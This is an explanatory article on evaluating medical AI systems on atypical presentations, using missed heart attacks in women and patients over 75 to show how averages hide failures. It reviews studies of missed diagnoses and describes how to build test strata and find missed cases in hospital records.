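# Testing high-stakes AI on atypical cases: lessons from research on missed diagnoses

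## What an atypical case is, and how tests of AI can leave it out

An atypical presentation is a case of a disease that lacks the features most often taught as signs of it. For example, two patients having heart attacks arrive at an emergency department. One is a man of 55 with crushing chest pain, and the other is a woman of 80 who is breathless and tired but has no pain. Almost anyone would suspect a heart attack in the man, but doctors are more likely to miss it in the woman. Developers now test AI systems that advise patients, sort them by urgency or read their scans. If they test a system only on patients like the man, they learn little about how it would handle the woman. Researchers who study missed diagnoses have developed ways to find and count cases like hers, and people who build or judge tests of AI can use the same methods.

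### How doctors diagnose a heart attack

A heart attack (myocardial infarction) is the death of heart muscle from lack of blood supply, most often because a clot has formed in an artery that feeds the heart. Doctors cannot inspect the muscle cells of a living patient, so they infer the damage. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, a joint statement of four cardiology bodies by Mills, Newby and colleagues, sets out the current international criteria. These require a blood test showing that the heart muscle has just been injured, and at least one sign that a shortage of blood caused the injury: symptoms, changes on the electrocardiogram, or certain findings on imaging.

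The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Its most urgent finding is ST elevation, a raised stretch of the tracing after the main spike of each beat, which generally means an artery has closed and needs reopening at once. The blood test measures troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. The troponin level has to rise or fall between samples, and at least one measurement has to be higher than in 99% of healthy people of the same sex.

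Both tests have weaknesses, some of which matter more for the woman than for the man. The ECG is often normal during a heart attack, whatever the patient's age or sex. Healthy women have lower troponin levels than healthy men, so a laboratory that applies one limit to everybody will miss heart injury in some women. However, according to Mills and colleagues, 1 in 3 patients over 75 with a possible heart attack have a raised troponin, compared with 1 in 20 patients under 50, partly because kidney disease and long-standing heart disease also raise it. A single high value is therefore weaker evidence of a heart attack in her than in him. Most studies that set the normal range included too few old people to establish what is normal at 80.

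These tests help only if someone orders them. *Sex-specific differences in the prognostic value of ischemic pre-hospital ECGs* notes that guidelines call for an ECG within ten minutes in every patient with a suspected acute coronary syndrome (the umbrella term for heart attacks and unstable angina). In an emergency department, the first people who have to suspect it are often the staff at the desk, who apply a short list of criteria before any doctor has seen the patient. Yiadom, Baugh and colleagues (2017), in *Performance of Emergency Department Screening Criteria for an Early ECG*, call that list the true screening test. They studied about 470,000 adults who came to seven American emergency departments in 2014. Of the 407 with a diagnosed ST-elevation heart attack, 52 (12.8%) had no ECG within 15 minutes, and their typical wait was 31 minutes longer than that of the others. The share of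 these patients without an ECG within 15 minutes ranged from 3.4% in the best department to 32.6% in the worst.

Yiadom and colleagues worked from hospital totals, which do not show what symptoms the 52 patients had. A late ECG is a delay but not necessarily a missed diagnosis, and the 407 do not include patients whose heart attacks the hospital never recognised. Still, the delay arose before the ECG, when someone had to suspect a heart problem. An AI system that answers a worried person at home works at the same point, usually with only a few sentences about symptoms.

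### What makes a presentation atypical

A presentation is the set of symptoms, signs and first test results a patient arrives with. Researchers usually call a presentation atypical when it lacks features expected of the disease. For example, *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) uses an older definition, "a shortage of prototypical features". Prototypical features are those most frequent in the disease or commonly listed in textbooks.

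In practice, definitions of an atypical case vary a good deal. Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*, reviewed 56 papers and found that only 34 described how they defined or measured atypicality. Definitions differed even among papers on the same disease. Several studies of heart attacks and related conditions counted every patient without chest pain as atypical, while one counted only patients whose main complaint was throat discomfort, so miss rates from two such studies are hardly comparable.

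Harada and colleagues propose sorting the features of a case into four kinds. Primary features are listed in every textbook, such as chest pain in a heart attack. Suggestive features are not classic but still bring the disease to mind, such as shock with fluid in the lungs. Uncommon features belong to the disease but seldom occur. Chameleon features are classic signs of some other disease, such as a sudden change in mental state when the cause is a stroke. The 80-year-old woman has no primary feature. A doctor already thinking of the heart might find her breathlessness suggestive, while one thinking of pneumonia would consider it a chameleon feature. The scheme partly allows for this difference because Harada and colleagues describe atypicality as the gap between the patient and the physician's own picture of the disease. They intend the scheme for describing cases, not for scoring them numerically.

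Some cardiologists, including Mills and colleagues, discourage the terms "typical" and "atypical" because the symptoms that doctors label atypical are more common among women and the label may contribute to late diagnosis. What counts as atypical also changes over time. *Definitions and Measurements for Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors* points out that doctors regarded loss of taste as an atypical symptom of COVID-19 early in the pandemic, but not later. Test builders can avoid most of the dispute by naming the absent feature. For example, they can write "heart attack without chest pain" instead of "atypical heart attack", so that every reader understands the term to cover the same cases.

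### Missed diagnoses and the terms of a test

A missed diagnosis occurs when a patient has a disease that somebody could have recognised at a visit, but nobody did. If the department sends the woman home with antibiotics for a chest infection when she is having a heart attack, it has missed her diagnosis. If she had never asked for help, her heart attack would still have gone unrecognised, but it would not count as a missed diagnosis.

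The phrase "could have recognised" is important here. In *Framing diagnostic error*, Hunter, Singareddy and Mundt (2024) collect several competing definitions and point out that an error can mean a departure from the truth or from what a clinician could reasonably have concluded at the time. The difference matters for AI because nobody can tell from breathlessness and fatigue alone that a woman of 80 is having a heart attack, so it would be odd to fault a system for not diagnosing one. But it is fair to expect the system to treat a heart attack as a serious possibility and to send her for an ECG immediately.

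An evaluator has to write down that expectation before the test begins. A test set is the collection of cases used to test an AI system, and a published test set is called a benchmark. Many medical test sets consist of vignettes, which are short written patient cases. Each vignette comes with a reference answer that the evaluator uses to score the system's response. For both patients, the reference answer would be immediate emergency care.

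Several scores follow from the comparison:

- The miss rate is the share of cases with the disease that the system fails to recognise. A system that recognises the man's heart attack and takes the woman's for a chest infection has a miss rate of 50% on the two of them. (Medical papers more often report sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate.)
- Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that the system correctly clears. Measuring it takes other patients, say a man of 55 with a strained chest muscle and a woman of 80 who really does have a chest infection.
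- Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, such as telling the woman to see her family doctor next week.
- Over-triage means advising more urgent care than the case needs, such as calling an ambulance for the man with the strained muscle.

A low miss rate alone does not prove that a system is good. A system that sends everyone to hospital never misses a heart attack, but its specificity is zero because it also sends everyone who isn't having one.

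Such a test can leave out patients like the woman at several points. In *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) trace most evaluations of symptom-checking apps to a 2015 study with 45 vignettes, drawn from medical resources that included textbooks. Vignettes like these tend to be idealised and unambiguous, and Kopka and Feufel write that current evaluations do not specifically include atypical presentations. They expect that it will be hard to agree on a reliable reference answer for atypical cases.

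Their own remedy for poor vignettes could lead tests to leave out even more atypical cases. They advise evaluators to discard any case on which success does not correlate with success on the test as a whole. But a blind spot shared by strong and weak systems would make them fail a case equally often, and the rule would then discard that case. They let evaluators keep a case that no system solves, provided it is clinically plausible and physicians can solve it. The same exception seems worth extending to cases that fail the correlation check.

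A vignette also makes diagnosis easier by presenting the relevant facts in good order. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) cite an evaluation in which diagnostic accuracy was 94.5% when the AI worked directly from clinical vignettes, but 34.5% when laypeople had to convey the details to it. They attribute most of the drop to incomplete or misrepresented information.

### Rare diseases, unusual presentations and neglected patients

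In medicine, the terms "edge cases" and "hard cases" refer to at least three different kinds of case, though people often speak as if they were all alike. A test set can cover one kind thoroughly and omit the others.

Rare diseases already have large test sets. For example, *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* describes 4,917 vignettes spanning 360 genetic diseases. A system could do well on all of them and still send the 80-year-old woman home, because heart attacks are among the most common serious diseases and so wouldn't be in a test set of rare ones.

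Her case is a common disease with an unusual presentation. Shikino and colleagues used 25 vignettes of this kind, including appendicitis, asthma and a heart attack in a woman of 55. Two physicians graded each case from 1 (nearly typical) to 4 (markedly atypical). The ChatGPT of March 2024 listed the right diagnosis among its first five for 67% of the grade 1 cases and 17% of the grade 4 cases. Each grade had only a handful of cases and the model is long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about present systems, but the grading is still a useful design. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested image-reading models on 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of atypical anatomy, and GPT-5 was 36 percentage points less accurate on the atypical ones. This is evidence by analogy, because unusual anatomy is different from an unusual presentation of a disease.

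The last kind of atypical case is a common presentation in a group of patients who are poorly represented in the data. Suppose the 80-year-old woman did have crushing chest pain, as most older patients with heart attacks do. Her symptoms would then match the textbook, but evaluators still couldn't tell from a test set made up mostly of middle-aged men how a system would handle her troponin result. They often cannot check for this gap because the figures do not exist. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 19% came with information on age subgroups and fewer than 4% with information on race or ethnicity.

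Each gap has to be filled in a different way. Adding diseases to a test will not fill a gap in presentations, and a wider range of presentations will not help much if every patient is 55. The woman as first described, old and without pain, falls into both of the last two gaps. What follows is mainly about those two.

### How an average hides the cases that matter

Suppose a test set contains 500 heart attack cases, and the patient has chest pain in all but 25 of them. The cases with chest pain and the cases without it are two subsets, and each is called a stratum if it is fixed before the test begins.

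| Stratum | Cases | Miss rate | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, typical presentation | 475 | 2% | 9.5 |
| Heart attack, atypical presentation | 25 | 20% | 5 |
| All heart attacks | 500 | 2.9% | 14.5 |

The miss rates of 2% and 20% are invented, and they will serve as the running example from here on. The system is ten times as likely to miss a patient like the woman, yet its overall miss rate is 2.9%. If it missed all 25 atypical cases, the overall rate would still be only 6.9%, and its developer could truthfully advertise that it recognises 93% of heart attacks. Or suppose that an update halves the typical miss rate to 1% and doubles the atypical one to 40%. The overall figure moves from 2.9% to 2.95%, which nobody would notice. (The average also depends on how many atypical cases the test set happens to contain, which an evaluator can correct by reweighting.)

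Real systems have shown the same pattern. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) re-examined a program that detected hip fractures on X-rays. It missed 1.9% of 643 fractures, but 10% of the 38 that a radiologist had labelled subtle. Their results for a program that detected collapsed lungs were more worrying, because it did much worse on patients who had not been treated with a chest drain and were still in danger. Some 80% of the collapsed lungs in its test set already had a drain.

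The choice of score can also hide a model's failures in a stratum. Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and used a clustering program to sort the test images into 15 groups. Accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, was 87% overall and 61% in the worst group. Yet the model missed only about 2% of the enlarged hearts in that group, because it classified nearly every heart there as enlarged. In another group, with many heavy men, the model missed about 90% of the enlarged hearts (with a wide margin of error), but its accuracy was 89%, slightly above the overall figure. Most images in that group showed no enlargement, and the model's correct answers on those images kept accuracy high. For a disease that kills when doctors miss it, an evaluator needs both the miss rate and the specificity for each stratum.

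Such a table can include a row for atypical cases only if someone has defined that stratum and collected cases for it. To do this, an evaluator first establishes which patients doctors miss and finds those missed cases in hospital records. The evaluator then checks which presentations an existing test set lacks and obtains them from records, case reports, expert writing or simulation. Some of the new cases should come in matched pairs, identical except for one deliberately changed feature, so that a difference in the answers has only one likely cause. The next steps are to decide how many cases each stratum needs and how much weight it carries, choose how to put the cases to the AI system, and score its misses against its false alarms.

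## Establishing who is missed: heart attacks in women and older patients

To build strata of easily missed heart attacks, an evaluator needs to know which patients doctors miss. Some studies count the heart attack patients whom doctors sent home, while others count those who had no chest pain, whether or not anyone missed them. In the best-known American studies, about 35% of heart attack patients had no chest pain and about 2% were missed. People often quote the first figure as if it were the second.

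### Patients whom emergency departments sent home

The 2% comes from Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues (2000), in *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department*. They studied 10,689 patients who came to ten American hospitals with chest pain or other symptoms that suggested a shortage of blood to the heart. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary, *Missed diagnosis of heart attack or angina*, the researchers collected data again 30 days later, including on patients who had gone home. Doctors had sent home 19 of the 889 patients with a heart attack (2.1%). They had also sent home 22 of the 966 patients (2.3%) with unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but the muscle has not yet died.

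Pope and colleagues then looked for traits that made a mistaken discharge more likely, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who experience it divided by the number who do not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For rare events like these, a ratio of 2 means roughly double the risk.

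| Trait | Odds ratio for being sent home | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Woman under 55 | 6.7 | 1.4 to 32.5 |
| Nonwhite | 2.2 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Breathlessness as chief symptom | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Normal or inconclusive ECG | 3.3 | 1.7 to 6.3 |

These ratios cover heart attacks and unstable angina combined. For heart attacks alone, Pope and colleagues single out being nonwhite (4.5) and having a normal or inconclusive ECG (7.7). The ratio of 6.7 for young women therefore applies to both conditions together, although writers sometimes present it as a finding about heart attacks alone.

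The estimate is also very imprecise. The data fit a risk only slightly higher than that of other patients, or one thirty times as high, because the whole analysis rests on 41 missed patients. In a simple comparison of two groups, the variance of the logarithm of an odds ratio is about 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, where a and c are the numbers of missed patients in the two groups and b and d are the numbers admitted. The admitted patients are far more numerous, so their terms add little. An interval from 1.4 to 32.5 corresponds to a variance of about 0.64, which implies that one group had only about two missed patients. (This is a rough guide, because Pope and colleagues adjusted for several traits, which tends to widen intervals.) Different decisions by two or three doctors could have changed the result substantially. The study gives good reason to include young women in a test, but not to assume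 that doctors miss them 6.7 times as often.

A larger sample comes from linking hospital admissions to the same patients' earlier emergency visits. In 2007, hospitals in nine American states admitted 111,973 adults with a heart attack. In the week before, emergency departments had released 993 of them (0.9%) after a visit for chest pain or a heart condition, and these 993 are probable misses. Their traits differ from those in the older study:

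- Sex made no difference. Women were 39% of the probable misses and 40% of the other admissions.
- Older patients had lower odds of a miss. Compared with patients aged 18 to 44, the odds ratio was 0.70 at ages 45 to 64, 0.61 at 65 to 74, and 0.49 at 75 and over.
- Black patients had higher odds than white patients, with a ratio of 1.31.
- The hospital mattered more than any of these. Where it had a catheterisation laboratory, in which doctors can examine and open blocked arteries, the odds were about a fifth of those elsewhere.

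The finding on sex does not rule out a problem among young women, because the analysis estimated a single effect of sex for all ages and could have averaged away a difference confined to the youngest patients. The finding on hospitals matters for choosing test cases. Cases from a large teaching hospital may not be representative of misses, since the records suggest that most misses occur at smaller hospitals with less equipment.

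The low odds for patients over 75 depend on what counted as a miss. The analysis left out another 434 emergency visits in the same records that took place in the week before admission and ended with some other diagnosis. They include 127 visits for diseases of the lower airways, 94 for abdominal pain, 32 for fainting and 25 for malaise and fatigue. If a department sent the 80-year-old woman home with antibiotics for a chest infection, her visit would be among the 434. Many of these visits probably had nothing to do with the heart, since visits for such complaints were spread fairly evenly over the week, while those for chest pain and heart conditions clustered in the last few days before admission. But some were presumably misses, and patients without chest pain are the most likely to be among them.

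### Heart attacks without chest pain

The 35% comes from a much larger dataset. *Association of age and sex with myocardial infarction symptom presentation* (Canto, Rogers and colleagues, 2012) analysed 1,143,513 patients from an American registry of people admitted with a heart attack between 1994 and 2006. Their records showed no chest pain in 42.0% of the women, 30.7% of the men and 35.4% of all patients. The registry defined chest pain broadly, including any discomfort, pressure or tightness in the chest, as well as pain in the arm, neck or jaw, according to *Painless MI in Younger Women More Deadly* on the medical news site MDedge.

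Some of the gap between women and men is due to age. The women averaged 73.9 years and the men 66.5, as the American College of Cardiology's summary of the paper notes, and older patients of both sexes more often lack chest pain. Canto and colleagues therefore compared women with men in the same age group, adjusting for other differences:

| Age | Odds ratio for having no chest pain, women against men |
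|---|---|
| Under 45 | 1.30 |
| 45 to 54 | 1.26 |
| 55 to 64 | 1.24 |
| 65 to 74 | 1.13 |
| 75 and over | 1.03 |

The gap between women and men is widest among the young and almost disappears among the old, but heart attacks without chest pain are more common among older patients. UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching note from the University of Maryland, reports that almost a fifth of women under 45 had no chest pain, less than half the share among women of all ages. So a heart attack without chest pain is more common in an old man than in a young woman. An evaluator who fills a stratum with women to represent these heart attacks will leave out many of the people who have them.

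Other cardiologists doubted the figures. In *Reality Check* (2012), a New England Journal of Medicine blog post published the day after the paper, Harlan Krumholz wrote that almost 90% of the patients in his own group's recent studies had chest pain. He also cited GRACE, another large registry, in which 94% of men and 92% of women had it. Many of the physicians who replied had the same impression from their practice, but one, Thomas Benzoni, disagreed. He thought that a department that tests only patients with classic symptoms will find the disease only in those patients, and that doctors discover the others when they start testing "the little old ladies with weak and dizzy".

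### Why the figures disagree

The most careful evidence against the 42% is *Presenting Symptoms in Men and Women Diagnosed With Myocardial Infarction* (Ferry, Anand and colleagues, 2019). It studied 1,941 patients in the emergency department of the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh, as part of a trial of troponin testing called High-STEACS. Patients were eligible if a doctor ordered a troponin test for a suspected acute coronary syndrome. A research nurse who did not know the result asked them about their symptoms, and physicians later settled the diagnosis. Among patients whose heart attack began in a heart artery, 84 of 90 women and 171 of 184 men had chest pain, which is 93% of each. When another illness had brought on the heart attack, 82% of women and 87% of men had chest pain.

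A common explanation for the conflict is that patients entered the two datasets differently. The registry took people with a confirmed heart attack, while the Edinburgh study took people whom a doctor suspected of having one. Recruiting patients on suspicion can inflate the share with chest pain, because a patient who is merely tired may never be given the troponin blood test needed to enter the study. Ferry and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that doctors order troponin tests so freely that the study will have captured a broad range of patients. They consider registries more prone to bias because they include only diagnosed patients. The Edinburgh study also excluded heart attacks with ST elevation and anyone unable to consent, which would rule out many confused or very ill old people.

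The route of entry cannot be the whole explanation, though. The VIRGO study recruited patients aged 18 to 55 at 103 American hospitals. According to *Association of marital/partner status with hospital readmission among young adults*, which uses the same cohort, they all had raised cardiac enzymes and either symptoms or ECG changes that supported the diagnosis. These were confirmed heart attacks, as in the registry, yet 87.0% of the women and 89.5% of the men had chest pain. The patients' youth accounts for some of that. But in *Trends in comorbidities and risk factors of patients*, Schmitz, Kirchberger and colleagues (2026) studied 16,848 first heart attacks in patients up to the age of 74 in and around Augsburg, Germany, and report typical chest pain in 86.4% of the women and 87.3% of the men.

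The VIRGO, Augsburg and Edinburgh studies used patient interviews, while the American registry relied on hospital charts. Ferry and colleagues point out that when a patient describes "discomfort" or "pressure", the chart may record this as no chest pain. Evidence from Pakistan fits their explanation. *Identification of Gender Differences in Acute Myocardial Infarction Presentation and Management* used software to search the discharge summaries of heart attack patients at Aga Khan University Hospital. Among the summaries that described symptoms, 56% of women's and 69% of men's mentioned chest pain, almost the same as in the American registry.

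| Dataset | Patients | How researchers learned of symptoms | Women with chest pain | Men with chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American registry (Canto and colleagues) | Confirmed, all ages | Hospital charts | 58% | 69% |
| Aga Khan University Hospital | Confirmed | Discharge summaries | 56% | 69% |
| VIRGO | Confirmed, aged 18 to 55 | Interview | 87% | 90% |
| Augsburg (Schmitz and colleagues) | Confirmed, first heart attack, aged 25 to 74 | Interview | 86% | 87% |
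| High-STEACS (Ferry and colleagues) | Suspected, no ST elevation | Interview | 93% | 93% |

How researchers learned of the symptoms seems to matter more than how patients entered the studies. It is hard to be sure, because the interviewed patients were also generally younger and had to be well enough to talk. The true share of heart attacks without chest pain is probably well below 42% for women, but higher than 7% once the very old and the very ill are included.

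*Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration* uses records of calls to a Danish emergency number and a medical helpline. These records are useful here because they come from the point when people first ask for help.

The Danish researchers examined 5,418 calls about people who were diagnosed with a heart attack within 24 hours. In 24.2% of the calls, the main symptom recorded was not chest pain. Those patients had a median age of 73.5, compared with 67.5 for the rest. The 24.2% figure excludes nursing home residents, so the share among all callers may be higher. For an AI system that answers worried people at home, about a quarter is a more realistic starting point than 7% or 42%.

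The dispute also matters for writing vignettes from hospital records. If a chart lists "no chest pain" for a woman who complained of tightness, a vignette based on the chart will misrepresent her symptoms. Vignettes should keep the patient's own words when they are available.

### What is known about patients over 75

There is strong evidence that patients over 75 often have heart attacks without chest pain, but much less on how often doctors miss those heart attacks. *Retrospective Analysis of Atypical Chest Pain Presentations in Older Adults* (Somo, Okobi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why this is hard to measure. It used national survey data on 2,470 emergency visits by Americans aged 65 and over. Only 15 visits ended with a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, and in 7 of those the patient had symptoms such as breathlessness or weakness but no chest pain. About the same share of the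 other 2,455 visits involved such symptoms. But the survey did not follow patients after the visit, so any missed heart attacks would be among those 2,455 visits and could not be identified. The study therefore cannot show whether unusual symptoms lead to missed diagnoses.

It is also uncertain whether women at this age are more likely than men to have no chest pain. Canto and colleagues found almost no difference between women and men over 75. But *Gender Differences among Elderly Patients with Primary Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* reports that 22.2% of women and 12.3% of men had no chest pain, among older patients whose blocked arteries doctors had urgently reopened. A test should therefore include both sexes among its oldest patients and report their results separately.

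Heart attack patients without pain died more often in an emergency registry described in *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* (2026). In hospital, 1.3% of patients with typical chest pain died, compared with 9.0% of those with neither chest pain nor pain in the upper abdomen. Only 2.7% of patients with ST elevation had neither kind of pain, but 29.4% of those without pain died. Patients without pain tend to be older, so these figures do not show how many deaths a faster diagnosis would have prevented.

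### Recent evidence on women

VIRGO weakly suggests that doctors overlook early warnings more often in young women than in young men. Before their heart attack, 29.5% of the women and 22.1% of the men had sought care for similar symptoms. Among those who had, 53% of the women and 37% of the men said their provider had not thought the heart was the cause. That works out to about 16% of all the women and 8% of all the men. The patients recalled these visits after learning their diagnosis, and some of the early symptoms may have had another cause, so the figures are not miss rates.

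Newer studies also suggest that doctors miss heart disease more often in women, but they do not settle the question. *First myocardial infarction* (2025) covers more than four million people and reports that 82.5% of the women had visited a physician before their heart attack, compared with 74.3% of the men. Doctors therefore had more chances to notice something in the women, but the study does not count how many did. In *Gender disparities in delayed angina diagnosis* (2025), women made up 63% of 874 Americans classed as having missed angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart, not a heart attack). *Challenges and Burdens in the Coronary Artery Disease Care Pathway* (Kodeboina, Piayda and colleagues, 2023) cites misdiagnosis rates for acute coronary syndromes of 5% in women and 3% in men. A 2026 review in the BMJ, which Patel summarises in *High stakes*, concludes that misdiagnosis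 of women persists.

None of this replaces a study like Pope and colleagues', which followed emergency patients forward in time and counted the missed diagnoses. A sex difference among younger patients is plausible, but its current size is unknown.

### The dispute over "typical" and "atypical"

The 2026 international definition sides largely with the interview studies. Mills and colleagues write that most people with a heart attack have chest pain, and that the share is similar in women and men. They add that pain is absent more often in older people and in people with diabetes, though most of them still have it. (Nicholas Mills is also an author of the Edinburgh study, so the two are not fully independent.)

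Mills and colleagues discourage the words "typical" and "atypical", as explained earlier, and suggest "chest discomfort" as a better name for the main symptom, since patients often describe pressure, tightness or squeezing. They also note that women more often have other symptoms alongside chest pain, such as nausea or pain between the shoulder blades, and that both patients and clinicians are less likely to connect these with the heart. A woman with the textbook symptom may therefore still be harder to diagnose, because her other symptoms draw attention away from it.

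Other papers reject the words "typical" and "atypical" but put more weight on the differences between women and men. *Symptoms of Infarction in Women* pools 15 prospective studies with 10,730 patients. Among patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome, women were 1.4 times as likely as men to have nausea or vomiting and 1.78 times as likely to have shoulder pain. The paper concludes that there is a distinct female presentation. The 2021 American chest pain guideline also dropped the term "atypical chest pain", according to *Sex disparities in STEMI pathophysiology*.

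The Edinburgh study is the best argument against using the label "atypical" when building a test. Ferry and colleagues called pain typical if it was in the chest, arm or jaw and the patient described it as dull, heavy, tight, crushing or similar. By that definition, 77% of the women with a heart attack had typical pain, but only 59% of the men. Nearly all of the men had chest pain, but 41% counted as atypical because the definition excluded burning and stabbing pains. A group of "atypical heart attack" test cases based on this definition would contain mostly men with chest pain, whereas one based on the registry's data would contain people without chest pain, half of them women.

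### Defining strata by combinations of features

A stratum defined by sex alone has a similar problem. Of 100 women with heart attacks, about 7 would have no chest pain if they were drawn from the Edinburgh study, and about 42 if they were drawn from the American registry. A system could have very different miss rates on the two sets, even though both are labelled "women". It is better to define each stratum by a combination of age, sex, main symptom and first test result. *Sex Differences in Symptom Phenotypes Among Patients With Acute Myocardial Infarction* takes a similar approach, using VIRGO data to study how symptoms combine in individual patients, because physicians start a diagnosis by recognising familiar combinations of symptoms.

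The first test result belongs in the definition because symptoms alone are little help once a doctor suspects a heart problem. In the Edinburgh study, 11.9% of the women had a heart attack that began in a heart artery. Pain of a typical quality had a likelihood ratio of 1.18, which raises that probability to only about 13.8%. In men, the quality of the pain made no detectable difference. But a normal ECG was the trait most strongly linked to a missed heart attack in the study by Pope and colleagues.

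The Edinburgh researchers used separate troponin limits of 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men. The previous test, with its single limit of 50, would not have flagged 30% of the women who had heart attacks, compared with 5% of the men. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports that in the full trial of 48,282 patients, the new test and limits increased the number of women identified with heart muscle injury by 42%, and the number of men by 6%. Older hospital records may therefore list some women who had heart attacks as not having had one. An evaluator who takes reference answers from such records would mark an AI system wrong for recognising those heart attacks.

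Combining three age bands, two sexes, three kinds of symptom and three kinds of test result would already give 54 strata, which is too many to fill. The following eight are one manageable selection, and every case in them is a heart attack.

| Patient | Main symptom | First test result | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 55 to 74 | Crushing chest pain | ST elevation | The textbook case, for comparison |
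| Man, 55 to 74 | Burning or stabbing chest pain | Normal ECG | Pain of this kind is common in men with heart attacks |
| Woman under 55 | Chest pain with nausea and back pain | Normal ECG | Other symptoms may distract from the chest pain |
| Woman under 55 | Breathlessness, no chest pain | Normal ECG | Combines three traits linked to mistaken discharge |
| Woman, 55 to 74 | Chest pressure | Troponin between 16 and 34, then rising | A single limit for both sexes can miss it |
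| Woman, 75 or over | Breathlessness and fatigue, no chest pain | Normal ECG | Pain is often absent at this age |
| Man, 75 or over | Breathlessness and fatigue, no chest pain | Normal ECG | Old men often lack pain too |
| Woman or man, 75 or over | Chest pressure | Normal ECG | The most common symptom, in an age group that test sets may neglect |

The evidence behind the rows is uneven. The rows for young women are based on small or indirect studies of missed heart attacks. The rows for older patients without pain are based mainly on data about how often pain is absent and how many of these patients die.

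Race has no row of its own because Mills and colleagues find no consistent pattern of symptoms by race that would help with diagnosis. But both American studies of mistaken discharge found more misses among Black or nonwhite patients, so an evaluator can vary and record the patient's race within every stratum, and do the same for diabetes. Comparing the two strata of breathless patients over 75 gives a first indication of whether sex affects the system's answers, though pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex test this more precisely.

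The list also has to suit the system being tested. A system that advises people at home usually has no test results, so its evaluator can drop that column. The case of the woman with a borderline troponin then describes only a woman aged 55 to 74 with chest pressure, and the system should tell her to call an ambulance.

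## Finding missed cases in hospital records

After choosing the strata, an evaluator needs to find real patients whose diagnoses doctors missed. No hospital keeps a list of them. When a department sends home a woman with a heart attack, it files her visit under another diagnosis and may never learn of the mistake unless she comes back. Researchers find such patients by linking a visit that ended with a harmless diagnosis to a later admission that revealed a dangerous one.

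### How symptom-disease pair analysis works

Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018), in *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)*, describe how to make that link with billing codes and other data that hospitals already hold. Their main example is stroke, in which a blocked or burst blood vessel damages the brain. A small stroke at the back of the brain may cause nothing but dizziness, and doctors may mistake it for a harmless problem of the inner ear. The analysis runs as follows:

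1. Choose a dangerous disease and a symptom that doctors could put down to something harmless, such as stroke and dizziness.
2. Look back. Take every patient admitted with a stroke and search the previous 30 days for emergency visits after which the patient went home.
3. Subtract the visits that chance would produce. Some people go to an emergency department with a sprained ankle and happen to have a stroke a week later. If dizziness accounts for 1.5% of all visits that end with the patient going home, it should account for about 1.5% of these earlier visits too. Only a surplus points to missed strokes.
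4. Check the timing. Visits by patients with missed strokes should bunch together in the last days before admission. Visits for an unrelated complaint, such as back pain, should spread evenly over the month.
5. Look forward. Take everyone who went home with a diagnosis of harmless dizziness, and count the strokes among them in the next 30 days. Count their heart attacks as well. If strokes are unusually frequent at first and heart attacks are not, doctors were probably missing strokes. If both are frequent, the patients may simply have been in poor health.

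The look-back identifies symptoms that doctors may overlook, and the look-forward tests whether they do in a new group of patients. Both need a lot of data. Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend at least 50 to 100 admissions that follow a probable miss, which usually means starting from 5,000 to 50,000 visits. The method works only for diseases that get worse quickly. Untreated diabetes causes damage over years, so missed cases would not produce a cluster of admissions in the following month.

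### Heart attacks after a visit for chest pain or breathlessness

Sharp, Baecker and colleagues (2020), in *Missed acute myocardial infarction in the emergency department*, applied the method to nine years of records from Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, a health system that also insures its patients. They found 44,473 heart attack admissions. In the 30 days before admission, these patients had made 2,874 emergency visits after which they went home. Among the diagnoses at those visits that a heart attack could explain, chest pain and breathlessness were the most common, and both were more frequent than expected. They counted 574 probable misses, or 1.3% of the heart attacks.

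The 574 probably include some coincidences. The paper reports excess visits of 9.8% for chest pain and 3.4% for breathlessness. If those are shares of the 2,874 visits, the excess is only about 379 visits, or 0.9% of the heart attacks.

Sharp and colleagues then looked forward from 325,088 visits after which a patient went home with a diagnosis of chest pain or breathlessness. Within 30 days, 508 heart attack admissions followed. That is 0.16% of the visits, about an eighth of the look-back rate, although the two counts of missed patients are nearly the same. The difference comes from what each count is divided by:

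| Direction | Probable misses | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-back | 574 | 44,473 heart attack admissions | 1.3% |
| Look-forward | 508 | 325,088 visits for chest pain or breathlessness that ended with the patient going home | 0.16% |

Most people who go home with chest pain have nothing wrong with their hearts. If twice as many people with strained muscles came to the department, the look-forward rate would fall by almost half, even though doctors missed the same number of heart attacks. The look-back rate would stay the same, so it is closer to a miss rate.

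A developer could mislead people by quoting only the look-forward rate. Suppose 100,000 people with chest symptoms consult an AI system, and 200 of them are having a heart attack. The system tells 95,000 people to stay at home, including 150 of the 200. It has missed 75% of the heart attacks, but the developer could report that only 0.16% of the people it told to stay at home were having one, which sounds as safe as the emergency departments in California.

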